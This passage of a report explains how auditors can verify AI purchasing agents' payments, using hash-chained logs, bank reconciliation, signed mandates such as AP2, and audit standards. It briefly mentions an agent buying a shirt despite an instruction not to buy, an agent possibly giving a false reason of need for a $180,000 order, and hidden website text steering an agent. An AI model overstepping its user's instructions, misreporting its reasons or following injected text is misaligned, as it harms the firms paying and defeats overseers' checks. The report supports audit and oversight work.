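Once the log contains the right fields, the firm needs a way to show that nobody has altered them. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, which for SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, is 64 characters. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two texts with the same one. In the draft, the software builds the chain as follows:

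1. It takes the whole of the previous entry, including that entry's own link.
2. It puts the entry into a standard format, so that the same content always gives the same sequence of bytes.
3. It computes the SHA-256 fingerprint of those bytes.
4. It stores that fingerprint in the new entry.

The first entry has no link. To check the chain, an auditor recalculates each entry's fingerprint and compares it with the one recorded in the next entry.

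Here is an invented log of one day's payments, with the fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Payment | Stored link to previous entry | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:05, $12,000 to a steel supplier | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:40, $8,500 to a haulage firm | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 15:10, $31,000 to a toolmaker | b204 | e95a |

If someone changes the haulage payment to $5,800, the fingerprint of entry 2 is no longer b204. Entry 3 still contains b204, so the check fails there.

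Whoever controls the log can get around this by also changing the link in entry 3. The chain is then consistent again, but entry 3 has a new fingerprint. An outsider who received the original fingerprint, e95a, at the end of the day would notice the change, which is why auditors want someone outside the firm to hold such a checkpoint. A digital signature does not replace the checkpoint if the firm holds the signing key, because the firm can sign the altered version too.

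Someone could also delete entry 3, the last one, and the remaining two would still fit together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which a signed hash chain caught altered entries but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Sharif's draft recommends a closing entry with the number of entries and a combined hash. This helps only if an outsider holds a copy, because otherwise the firm can write a new closing entry.

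Suppose the agent also paid $9,000 to a consultancy at 13:20 and the software never logged it. Entry 3 would still link correctly to entry 2, and a closing count of three and the outsider's copy of e95a would both match the log. These checks would miss the payment because the chain protects only logged entries.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes a short proof that no analysis of such a log can solve this. Two versions of the day, one with three payments and one with a fourth that broke the policy, could produce identical logs. Any rule that uses only the log must then give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the day with four payments and "contradicted" would be wrong for the day with three, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

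### Matching the log with the bank's records

The bank's record settles the question because the agent does not write it. The auditor compares it with the log line by line, in both directions. The auditor looks in the log for each of the four payments the bank recorded that day and finds no entry for the $9,000. This tests completeness, meaning that the log includes everything that happened. Checking each log entry against the bank's record tests what auditors call occurrence, meaning that everything in the log did happen.

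Comparing only the totals can miss a false entry. Suppose someone at the firm notices the gap and adds an invented log entry for a $9,000 payment to the toolmaker. The log and the bank statement now both show four payments totaling $60,500. The line-by-line comparison still finds a payment to a consultancy with no log entry and a log entry for the toolmaker with no payment.

An unmatched payment may have come from a member of staff using the same account as the agent. To find out who made it, the auditor needs another record, such as the bank's note of which login or card authorised the payment. Giving the agent its own credentials largely avoids this problem. Some mismatches are harmless. A payment logged on 30 September may clear on 2 October, and a bank may show one debit for a whole batch. Coupa's agent averaged about 170 payments a batch, so an auditor of such a system would need the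 batch files as well as the statement. The comparison covers only the accounts, cards and digital wallets that the auditor knows about.

*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed mandates, would make measuring the log's completeness routine. The evaluation plan is to deliberately cause faults, such as restarts, and then measure what share of the calls recorded independently of the log also appear in it. The proposal sets a target of 100% but gives no results for this plan.

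The best experimental evidence for an outside record comes from software development. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding harness's log and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed as valid all 28 times. The researchers also kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of its traffic with the model and the processes it started. Comparing the ledger with the log in both directions exposed all 28 falsifications.

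In a harder test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading did much worse in an earlier set of runs. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones, while groups of three people, deciding by vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to purchasing. The finding about hash chains should carry over, because it depends on who writes the log and not on the agent's task.

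Logs also lose entries when no one is being dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had gaps left by this kind of rejection or one similar kind. In purchasing software, the same fault would omit the failed attempts that an auditor wants to see. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. This is less of a problem for payments, because a bank keeps its own record of them.

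The bank has no record of rejected quotes or the agent's stated purpose, so those records have to come from others. Suppliers hold copies of their quotes. The company that provides the model may hold the text that the model wrote, including any reason it gave before the order. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own ledger exactly. Where a provider keeps such copies, an auditor can use them to confirm that the agent wrote the reason on 10 September, but not that the reason was true.

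It may not even show that the agent saw the right facts. In another experiment, a harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model read the result. The model's side of the ledger then contained the false result, and only the record of what the test program had done exposed it. In purchasing, a tool could similarly change a delivery date before the agent reads the quote. The agent's reason would match everything it had read, and the auditor would find the error only in the supplier's own copy.

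### How much time recording takes

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program by members of the same research group, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. Aegis stops each call before it runs, scans its contents and applies the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and it keeps signed, hash-chained records. The researchers timed 1,000 calls in a row, and the delay they measured covers extracting the contents, the round trip to Aegis, classifying the contents and evaluating the policies. For the slowest 1% of calls, the delay was more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% to that time.

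Hashing probably accounts for little of this overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a median time of about 0.048 milliseconds to record and chain an event. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports a delay of about 2.7 milliseconds, including 1.1 for the policy decision and 0.8 for sealing the record. Both systems are prototypes run on different machines, so the figures show only the order of magnitude. They also leave out what a firm is likely to notice more, such as storing every quote and email, paying for the extra text when an agent writes out its reasons, and having someone review the payments that the software holds.

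### Which rules require a reason

Most of the rules and proposals on agent logs concern events, not reasons, and few of them apply to a purchasing agent at all.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. None of the three articles requires the log to contain a reason. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Sharif's draft, from August 2026, still gives the old date of 2 August 2026 and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

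These duties do not appear to apply to an ordinary purchasing agent. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, exam marking and assessing a person's creditworthiness, while Annex I covers products such as machinery and medical devices. Buying cloud capacity for a factory falls under neither annex. An agent that chooses individual freelancers might be covered, because Annex III's employment category includes selecting people for work.

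In the US, SEC Rule 17a-4 covers brokers and dealers in securities, so it would not apply to the manufacturer either. These firms must preserve specified records, including business communications, generally for three or six years. Electronic records must either be impossible to rewrite or erase, or have an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original after a change. The rule does not make firms write down why they traded, but if a broker's staff explain a trade in an email, the firm has to keep the email. It is less clear whether an agent's reasoning trace counts as a business communication.

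Sharif's draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. It is not binding and expires in February 2027. For systems that are high-risk under Annex III, it would require an entry before any action that moves money. The entry would record the decision to allow the payment, but the reason is optional and appears only as a hash.

The clearest request for reasons comes from the Fintech Open Source Foundation, an industry group whose guidance is voluntary. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* sets out four tiers:

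- Tier 0 keeps almost nothing beyond basic security logs, and suits low-stakes work that people review.
- Tier 1 records prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, so that staff can reconstruct what happened but not necessarily why.
- Tier 2 adds a written reason, which the agent has to produce before it calls a tool.
- Tier 3 adds fuller context and protection against tampering, and is meant for high-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems.

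The manufacturer's policy is closest to Tier 2. FINOS warns that some model providers hide part of their models' reasoning, so their customers cannot fully meet Tier 3 however much they spend. FINOS also states that Tier 1 falls short of Article 12 for high-risk systems. That reading seems stricter than the article, which requires a record of events.

US law requires accurate reasons in at least one field. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone credit must give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". As Guda and colleagues note, hidden text that changes an agent's decision can make the lender's notice inaccurate, even if it causes no other harm. Because a plausible reason is not enough, the lender needs records that show which factors the agent used. Regulation B does not cover a manufacturer's choice of cloud supplier. The duty to record a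 reason for the $180,000 order comes from the firm's own purchasing policy, and the firm could remove that duty in version 3.

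## Establishing which agent acted and on whose authority

Whether or not the manufacturer's policy requires a reason, someone at the firm needed the authority to spend $180,000 and had to delegate it to the agent. An auditor can often verify that authority more firmly than the reason, because granting it can leave records with several parties. But the auditor has to be able to link those records. Proof that the bank paid the supplier is of little use if nobody can tell which agent requested the payment or whether a person had approved the amount.

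### From the purchasing manager to the bank

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager authorises the order, the manufacturer's buying agent chooses the supplier, and a payment agent run by another company sends the money. The payment agent is a sub-agent because it gets its authority from the buying agent.

| Link | What the auditor has to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firm to manager | The manager could commit the firm to $180,000 | The firm's schedule of spending limits, as it stood that day |
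| Manager to buying agent | The manager gave this agent authority for this purchase | A signed mandate that identifies the agent and sets the limits |
| Buying agent to payment agent | The buying agent could pass authority on, and passed on no more than it had | A second authorisation that refers to the first |
| Buying agent to supplier | The supplier accepted an order from that agent | The supplier's signed offer and receipt |
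| Payment agent to bank | The bank paid that supplier that amount for that order | The bank's payment record, with a reference to the order |

A valid cryptographic signature on a mandate does not show that the signer had authority to approve the spending. A manager whose spending limit is $100,000 can sign a mandate for $200,000, and the signature will pass every technical check. The auditor has to look up the limit in the firm's files.

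### Identifying the agent

A name such as "Purchasing Assistant" does not show which agent acted, because a firm may run 40 copies of the same agent and anyone can give another program that name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing internet standards could solve this. Under the draft, each agent has one identifier, written like a web address, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists.

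The agent also needs a credential that ties its identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs requests with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A supplier can then tell that a signed request came from whoever holds the agent's private key.

Credentials should be short-lived, so that a thief has little time to use one. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, because the keys do not show who is using them. They also say that the language model must not see any credentials, since hidden text on a web page might cause it to reveal them. The model therefore writes the order, and the software around it signs it. The signature is evidence of which agent sent the order, but not of how the model arrived at it.

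An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it, according to Kasselman and colleagues' entry in the IETF's document register. The successor is AIMS, the September draft that sets the seven minimum audit fields. AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer, and bars those platforms from reassigning one agent's identifier to another. Without that rule, a firm could retire its buying agent in November and give the identifier to a recruitment agent in December. An auditor in February might then attribute the cloud order to the recruitment agent. Even under the rule, an agent's model may change while its identifier stays the same, so the auditor still needs the model version from the purchase log.

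### Approving a payee and an amount

A reviewer who knows which agent placed the order still needs to check that it had permission. AIMS builds on OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. An authorisation server issues a permission, called a grant, which the program presents as an access token.

A token can permit far more than the user wants on a given day. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid token that permits checkout, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop doesn't see the instruction not to buy, because it stays with the company that provides the agent.

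A click on "approve" in the agent's chat window is not enough to show that the agent had authority to act. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that, under AIMS, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. The agent's own interface generates the confirmation, so the auditor would be relying on the audited system for proof of its own permission. The wording may also be too vague, as with "Go ahead with the cloud order", which could refer to either the $150,000 quote or the $180,000 one.

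If a policy requires a person to approve each action and the details that determine its effect, *Auditable Claims* requires records outside the agent's control to show both the approval and those details. For a payment, the details include at least the payee and the amount.

As in the proof about unlogged payments, two versions of events leave the same records. In one version, the manager approves $180,000 for the chosen supplier. In the other, the manager approves $150,000 for the cheapest supplier, and the agent then changes the payee and the amount. If the only independent record is "cloud order approved, 09:05", an auditor cannot tell which version happened.

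The paper's worked case shows the difference. For one email, the authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The mail gateway delivered a matching email four seconds later, so the auditor could accept it. Another email had a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contained no grant for it. The user may well have meant to send that email, but it contradicted the firm's claim that a person approves every external email.

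*Auditable Claims* favors one approval for a defined batch over separate approvals for every action, because separate approvals may invite automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a machine proposes. By the same logic, a manager could approve 170 payments with one signature if the grant listed each payee and amount. A grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf would not count under the paper's example policy, because no person approved it.

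### How AP2 records permission

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, applies this idea to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers what it may pay. According to FARIGATE's software documentation, descriptions of Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates refer to version 0.1.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed mandate covers one particular order.

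If the user is present, the agent prepares both closed mandates and sends them to what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface. This is a screen run by conventional software, without a language model, where the user sees the order and signs the mandates. If the user will be absent, they sign open mandates there in advance. These contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent has chosen an order, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones.

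The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant. Before the purchase, the merchant signs a statement of the order and its terms, and the closed mandate contains a hash of that statement. The merchant verifies the signatures, recomputes the hash and checks that the order is within each limit in the open mandate. It then returns a receipt stating whether it accepted or rejected the mandate.

**The Payment Mandate** goes to the company that supplies the payment credential, such as a card token, and, where relevant, to the card network and the merchant's payment processor. It contains the same hash, which ties the payment to that order without listing the goods. AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature that differs each time, even for identical terms. Otherwise, someone who had the hash could identify the order by hashing likely orders until one matched. The payment processor returns a signed receipt.

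According to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

In a dispute, a reviewer recomputes the hash, verifies both mandates and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If these checks pass, the records are evidence of what the user and the companies saw. The merchant may hold its own copy of the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies may hold copies of the Payment Mandate, so an auditor may not have to rely on the agent's copies. But AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these copies or how to retrieve them.

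An auditor should also find out who controls each role. AP2 allows one company to perform several or all of the roles, so records that look independent may all come from the same company. AP2 also lets a verifier rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential belonging to the user. In that case, the auditor is relying on the provider's word that the user approved.

AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another or govern how an agent turns the user's request into the limits in a mandate. If the purchasing manager asks for a limit of $150,000 but the agent writes $200,000, and the manager signs without noticing, the mandate is still valid. Luitel proposes that the agent provider also keep the original request, so that an investigator can compare it with the mandate.

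### A mandate for the $180,000 order

Suppose that the manufacturer's supplier and payment companies all support AP2 for this kind of order and, for simplicity, that the buying agent also handles the payment. On 9 September, the purchasing manager signs open mandates that expire at the end of the next day. They allow the agent to buy cloud computing from any of the three suppliers that quoted, for delivery by 1 October, and to pay up to $200,000. The delivery deadline may have to be a custom limit, which AP2 permits if someone defines how to test it.

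| Record | Signed by | What an auditor can verify in February |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate, 9 September | Purchasing manager | The manager let this agent buy cloud computing from any of the three suppliers, for delivery by 1 October |
| Open Payment Mandate, 9 September | Purchasing manager | The manager let this agent pay any of them up to $200,000 |
| Statement of the order, 10 September | Chosen supplier | The supplier offered the capacity for $180,000, with delivery by 1 October |
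| Closed Checkout Mandate, 10 September | Agent | The agent accepted exactly those terms, and they fall within the manager's limits |
| Closed Payment Mandate, 10 September | Agent | The agent authorised $180,000 to that supplier for that order |
| Receipts, 10 September | Supplier and payment processor | Each accepted the mandate that it received |

These records would expose several kinds of tampering. If the agent had tried to pay a consultancy, the payee would have been outside the manager's limits. If the supplier later claimed that the price was $190,000, its altered statement would not match the hash in the closed mandates.

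The auditor should still look for a second order under the same open mandates. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting further open mandates until it receives a rejection for the previous one. However, each supplier sees only the order it receives, so it may not know that the agent has already bought from a competitor. The payment company is better placed to notice if both payments go through it.

### What a valid mandate leaves open

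The mandates would be just as valid if the agent had accepted the $150,000 quote. They show that the agent was allowed to spend the extra $30,000, but not why it did.

They also do not show that the order met the firm's purchasing policy. Whether it did depends on the delivery dates in the cheaper suppliers' emails. The chosen supplier checks the order against the mandate but normally cannot see those emails, so the firm would have to check the dates itself, before releasing the mandate or before the agent signs the order.

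The manager could keep more control by signing a closed mandate to pay this supplier exactly $180,000. The manager would then have approved the choice, but perhaps only because the agent claimed that no other supplier could deliver in time. The agent's actual reason for recommending this supplier would be no easier to verify.

Researchers have corrupted the context an agent used to make a purchase without invalidating any of the signatures. Signatures protect the terms from later changes, but they don't protect the material the agent read before choosing those terms. If hidden text on the supplier's website led the agent to the $180,000 offer, an auditor would find the same valid mandates as if the agent had actually compared the delivery dates.

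### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Visa's protocol

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, an open specification that the company introduced with Google in March 2026, links the signatures to a cardholder. It uses up to three layers:

1. The card issuer, or another credential provider, signs a credential that ties the cardholder to a cryptographic key.
2. The cardholder uses that key to sign either a particular purchase or a set of limits, together with the key of the agent that may use them.
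3. If the cardholder signed only limits, the agent signs the purchase that it chose, with one part for the merchant and another for the payment network.

A later reader can follow the signatures from the issuer to the cardholder and then to the agent, and check the payee and amount against the limits. For a company card, the signatures are good evidence that the employee who holds the card gave permission. They do not show whether the purchase was within the employee's spending limit at the firm, unless the card's controls enforce that limit.

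Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, is mainly meant to help merchants tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its web request to the merchant. The signature covers the site and page, the time, a single-use number, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The merchant checks the signature with a public key from a trusted directory.

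The merchant can therefore verify that a recognised agent recently sent that request to that page, and that nobody has copied and resent it. The signature does not show what the cardholder approved. Visa handles that in a related programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, where cardholders set spending limits and conditions for an agent. To check a purchase against those limits, an auditor would need records from Visa, the card issuer or the agent provider, as well as the merchant's record of the signed request.

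### Naming the algorithm behind a trade

Since January 2018, MiFIR, the EU regulation that accompanies the MiFID II directive, has required investment firms to report their transactions to a regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report must identify the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out.

A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/590, governs how firms name their algorithms. A firm must give each set of code or trading strategy that constitutes an algorithm its own designation, use that designation consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm. If several people or algorithms took part in carrying out a trade, the firm must determine which had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

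A regulator can use these designations to collect all the trades that a firm attributes to one algorithm and look for a pattern, but the designations do not explain any of the trades. They are also harder to apply to AI agents than to conventional trading software, because a new model or a rewritten instruction can change an agent's behaviour while the surrounding code stays the same. A firm would have to decide when such a change creates a new algorithm that needs a new designation.

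A manufacturer could adapt the EU rule to its own purchases, which the rule does not cover. It could give each combination of model and standing instructions its own identifier, and record in advance who is responsible when a manager approves an agent's recommendation.

### When each company holds part of the record

In Luitel's shirt example, the shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set. The companies may also use different identifiers. A shop might recognise the agent's provider but not the particular agent, while the payment service lists the customer under a different label.

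Luitel proposes that the agent provider sign a record linking the user's account, the agent, the task and the limits the user approved. Every company involved would include a task reference, a random identifier for that one job, in its own records. If the agent passed authority to another agent, the second agent would have to keep the same reference and stay within the original limits. The reference would not itself confer authority. An investigator could use it to find the related records, and the signed record would show what the user had allowed.

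The retailer would also check the limits at checkout, so an instruction not to buy could stop the order. For the $180,000 order, the manufacturer's order number could serve as the task reference if the supplier, the bank and the agent provider all recorded it. AP2's shared hash already links the order to the payment, but it does not link either to the manager's original request.

Official standards work has so far concentrated on a simpler setting. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on agent identity and permission. According to Luitel, its proposed first phase covers agents working inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. The manufacturer's agent may well be an untrusted outsider to the supplier.

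### What the AI AGENT Act would change

A bill in the US Senate would require some of these records for consumer purchases. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there and expects it to change in committee.

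The bill would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to act for them. The U.S. Senate discussion draft that preceded it in June defines a large platform as a consumer-facing service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would also make rules for verifying agents' requests and let users revoke their permission.

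The June draft would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and to provide them to the user on request. It exempts records the user has told the agent to delete, so an investigator could find that the relevant record had been lawfully deleted. The draft does not give merchants or banks the same right to see the records.

The draft goes further than AP2 on sub-agents. An agent could not transfer its authority to another company's agent without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. An auditor could then ask to see the user's permission for the transfer as well as for the purchase.

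S. 5051 would give NIST 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or develop model standards if none existed, for purposes including limited and revocable delegation, verification of an agent's identity, and auditable records of its actions. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies, from the user's request to the outcome. The agent provider could comply with the record-keeping duty while the shop and the payment service kept records that nobody could match to the provider's.

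According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss if an authenticated agent acts without authority. For instance, an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" could choose one that is much more expensive than the user expected. A complete record would show the instruction and the price, but people could still disagree about whether the instruction allowed that price.

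Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that the conditions the June draft relies on, including protection for privacy and security, are not yet in place. Even if Congress passes the bill, it probably won't cover the $180,000 order, because a business that sells computing capacity to manufacturers is unlikely to be a consumer-facing platform of that size. The manufacturer would have to use its contracts to get the records. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover logging, security, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. For this order, the manufacturer would also want the cloud supplier and the bank to keep the mandates, receipts and order number for as long as an auditor might ask for them.

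## Comparing the transaction with the firm's needs, prices and suppliers

The mandates and receipts let an auditor confirm that the agent had permission to pay this supplier $180,000. They don't show whether the manufacturer had any use for the computing power, but an auditor can look into that without access to the model, its instructions or its reasoning trace. The auditor compares the purchase with facts such as what the firm was short of, what other suppliers charged, who owns the seller and whether anyone used what was bought. Financial auditors already do this for deals that people arrange, so their standards are a good place to find a procedure.

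### Unusual transactions in a US audit

Paragraphs .66 to .67A of AS 2401, the PCAOB's fraud standard, cover "significant unusual transactions". These are significant transactions that fall outside a company's normal course of business or appear unusual because of their timing, size or nature. Auditors look for them by questioning managers, reading board minutes and testing entries in the accounts.

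The auditor has to understand the business purpose of each transaction, or the lack of one. They read the underlying documents and check whether the terms agree with people's explanations and the other evidence. They also check whether the company authorised the transaction under its own policies, and whether the other party can afford what it has promised, such as repaying money it owes the company. Where the terms create a serious risk, the auditor should consider confirming them, including any side agreement or supplier discount.

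The auditor then evaluates whether the purpose suggests that someone used the transaction to falsify the accounts or hide a theft. Paragraph .67 lists nine points to consider:

- The transaction has an overly complex form, for example because it runs through several companies in a group.
- It involves related parties outside the consolidated accounts.
- It involves related parties, or dealings with them, that the company had not disclosed to the auditor.
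- The other party seems unable to carry out its side without help from the company or a related party.
- The transaction lacks commercial or economic substance, alone or as part of a linked series.
- The other party is not formally related, but the two sides can agree terms that a more independent party might not get.
- The transaction helps the company reach a financial target.
- Managers care more about how to account for it than about its underlying economics.
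- Managers have discussed it with the audit committee or the board.

None of these points is conclusive. Corporate groups can be complex for ordinary reasons, and most profitable sales help a company reach a target. On the last point, the auditor should be concerned if there was no discussion. Paragraph .67A adds that the auditor must evaluate whether the company has properly accounted for and disclosed the transaction.

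The last two points assume that managers know about the deal. When an agent places an order on its own, managers may have no view on the accounting and may not know there is an order to report to the board. The auditor would then have to look for the pressure elsewhere, perhaps in a quarterly target that someone wrote into the agent's standing instructions.

### Suppliers connected to the buyer

A related party is a person or organisation whose ties to a company could influence the terms of a deal, such as a director's family business or another company under the same owner. The accounting rules that the company follows define the term exactly. The PCAOB's *AS 2410*, adopted in 2014 as Auditing Standard No. 18, covers these relationships. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2014) contains its text.

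Under the standard, the auditor asks managers who the company's related parties are, how large they are and who owns them. The auditor asks about the terms and business purpose of the transactions with them, and why the company chose a related party over an unrelated one. The auditor also asks which of these transactions the company failed to approve under its own policies and which received an exception. The auditor asks the same questions of other employees likely to know, such as internal auditors and in-house lawyers. The audit committee has to tell the auditor about any concerns its members have.

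Besides asking questions, the auditor has to test whether the company's list of related parties is accurate and complete. If information suggests a relationship that nobody mentioned, the auditor has to do more than question managers. An appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 18* gives examples of such information and where it may appear. An auditor who finds an undisclosed relationship has to consider why the company did not disclose it and whether there are others.

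An agent can create such a gap without anyone lying. It may buy from a company owned by a director's brother because its supplier file doesn't mention the relationship. The director knows who owns the company but may never hear about the purchase. To close the gap, the firm could keep a register of its directors' and employees' outside interests and regularly compare it with the agent's list of suppliers.

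### The international standard

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards for use in more than 130 jurisdictions. Paragraph 52 of its *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) gives auditors a duty much like the American one. They must evaluate whether the "business rationale" of a significant unusual transaction, or the lack of one, suggests false reporting or concealed theft. The warning signs are also similar, but the standard adds "unusual activities with no logical business rationale".

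The revision applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), so in October 2026 auditors still generally work under the older version. A comparison by Ciferi, a commercial vendor, lists the same evaluation of business rationale under paragraph 32 of that version.

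Paragraph 42 of the revision also suits agents well. It requires auditors to design their procedures without a bias towards evidence that supports management's claims. A checker who starts from an agent's fluent explanation can easily become biased in this way, because the explanation already lists the documents that support it. Choosing in advance which records will decide the matter, as for any auditable claim, helps to prevent this.

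Under paragraph 43, auditors should make some of their testing unpredictable, because people who know the usual procedures can hide things. If a firm reviews only orders above $50,000, its auditors might also test a few orders of $4,000 or $40,000 without notice.

### Purchases that fall outside an audit

All these duties are part of auditing a company's financial statements. The PCAOB's AS 2401 covers theft only where it makes those statements materially wrong, and the procedures in paragraph .66A apply only to transactions that are significant and unusual. AS 2410 requires detailed checks on a related-party transaction if the company has to disclose it or if it carries a significant risk of misstatement.

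Suppose the manufacturer has annual sales of $400 million. The cloud order is 0.045% of that, and cloud computing is an ordinary purchase for a manufacturer. An external auditor could follow the standard properly and never look at the order. The firm's internal auditors, or a regulator with a reason to investigate, can apply the procedures to smaller purchases, but neither standard requires them to.

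### Six checks for an agent's purchase

Adapted to one order, the procedures come down to six checks.

| Check | What the checker asks | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Need | What was the firm short of on the day of the order? | The forecast in force that day, current use, existing contracts |
| Alternatives | Could the firm have waited, used what it had or bought elsewhere? | All the quotes, including any the agent ignored |
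| Price | What did others charge for the same quantity, period and service? | Quotes, price lists, the firm's earlier purchases |
| Supplier ownership | Who owns the supplier, and does anyone at the buying firm have a stake in it? | Company registers, the firm's register of interests, bank details |
| Delivery | Did the firm receive what it paid for, and when? | Delivery notes, activation records, the people who received it |
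| Later use | Did anyone use it for the stated purpose? | Usage meters, stock counts, project records |

The checker should prefer records that neither the agent nor the supplier wrote. Often no such record exists for a quote, so the checker may have to ask the supplier to confirm it. International auditing standards require the auditor to keep control of such requests. The IAASB lists an unfamiliar email address and a missing original message as reasons to doubt a reply. For a purchase by an agent, this means finding the supplier's contact details somewhere other than the order and having the reply sent to a mailbox that the agent cannot read or write to.

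Even a confirmed quote can be false. The PCAOB notes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to, and that an outsider colluding with managers may send the auditor a false confirmation. A forged delivery note is easier to detect if the checker can go and see the goods, and cloud computing at least leaves usage records.

### The manufacturer's need on 10 September

On the day of the order, the manufacturer was using 62% of the computing capacity it already rented. Version 7 of the demand forecast, which was in force that day, predicted that use would grow by 30% in the fourth quarter. The firm's rule is to buy more capacity when it expects use to pass 85%.

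Growth of 30% would raise use from 62% to about 81% (62 × 1.3). The forecast therefore showed no shortfall and stayed below the firm's more cautious threshold, which use would have reached only with 37% growth. Under the firm's verdict rule for this claim, the forecast contradicts the agent's statement that the firm needed the capacity.

Before writing that down, the auditor should find out what the 62% measures. It may be a monthly average. If use in the busiest hours was 70%, the same growth would raise it to 91%, and the system could fail at those times even if average use stayed within the limit. The firm presumably based its 85% figure on either average or peak use, and the auditor should use the same measure. The auditor should also check that the existing contract runs to the end of December and that the spare capacity is of the right kind. A firm can have plenty of ordinary processors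 free but lack the graphics processors a job requires.

The 30% forecast may have been a poor one, but the claim still fails because the manufacturer's policy depends on what the approved forecast showed. A forecast of 90% would have shown only that the firm's rule allowed the purchase, not that the purchase was wise.

The figures also don't show why the agent claimed a need. It may have mistakenly added 30 percentage points to 62% and got 92%, which is above the threshold. Or it may have chosen the supplier for another reason and written a sentence about demand because orders usually include one.

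If the manufacturer did not need the capacity, it also had less reason to pay the higher price. It paid $30,000 more than the lowest quote to have the capacity by 1 October. Even if both cheaper suppliers had given later dates, early delivery is worth little to a firm that was not about to run short. Before comparing the prices, the auditor should check that the three quotes cover the same quantity, period and level of support, since the 20% difference might reflect a longer contract.

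The supplier's ownership matters because the supplier is new. A search that finds no link between its owners and anyone at the manufacturer makes insider fraud less likely. The supplier's website could still contain hidden text that manipulates the AI agent, since a supplier does not need an inside connection to do that.

### What the use figure adds

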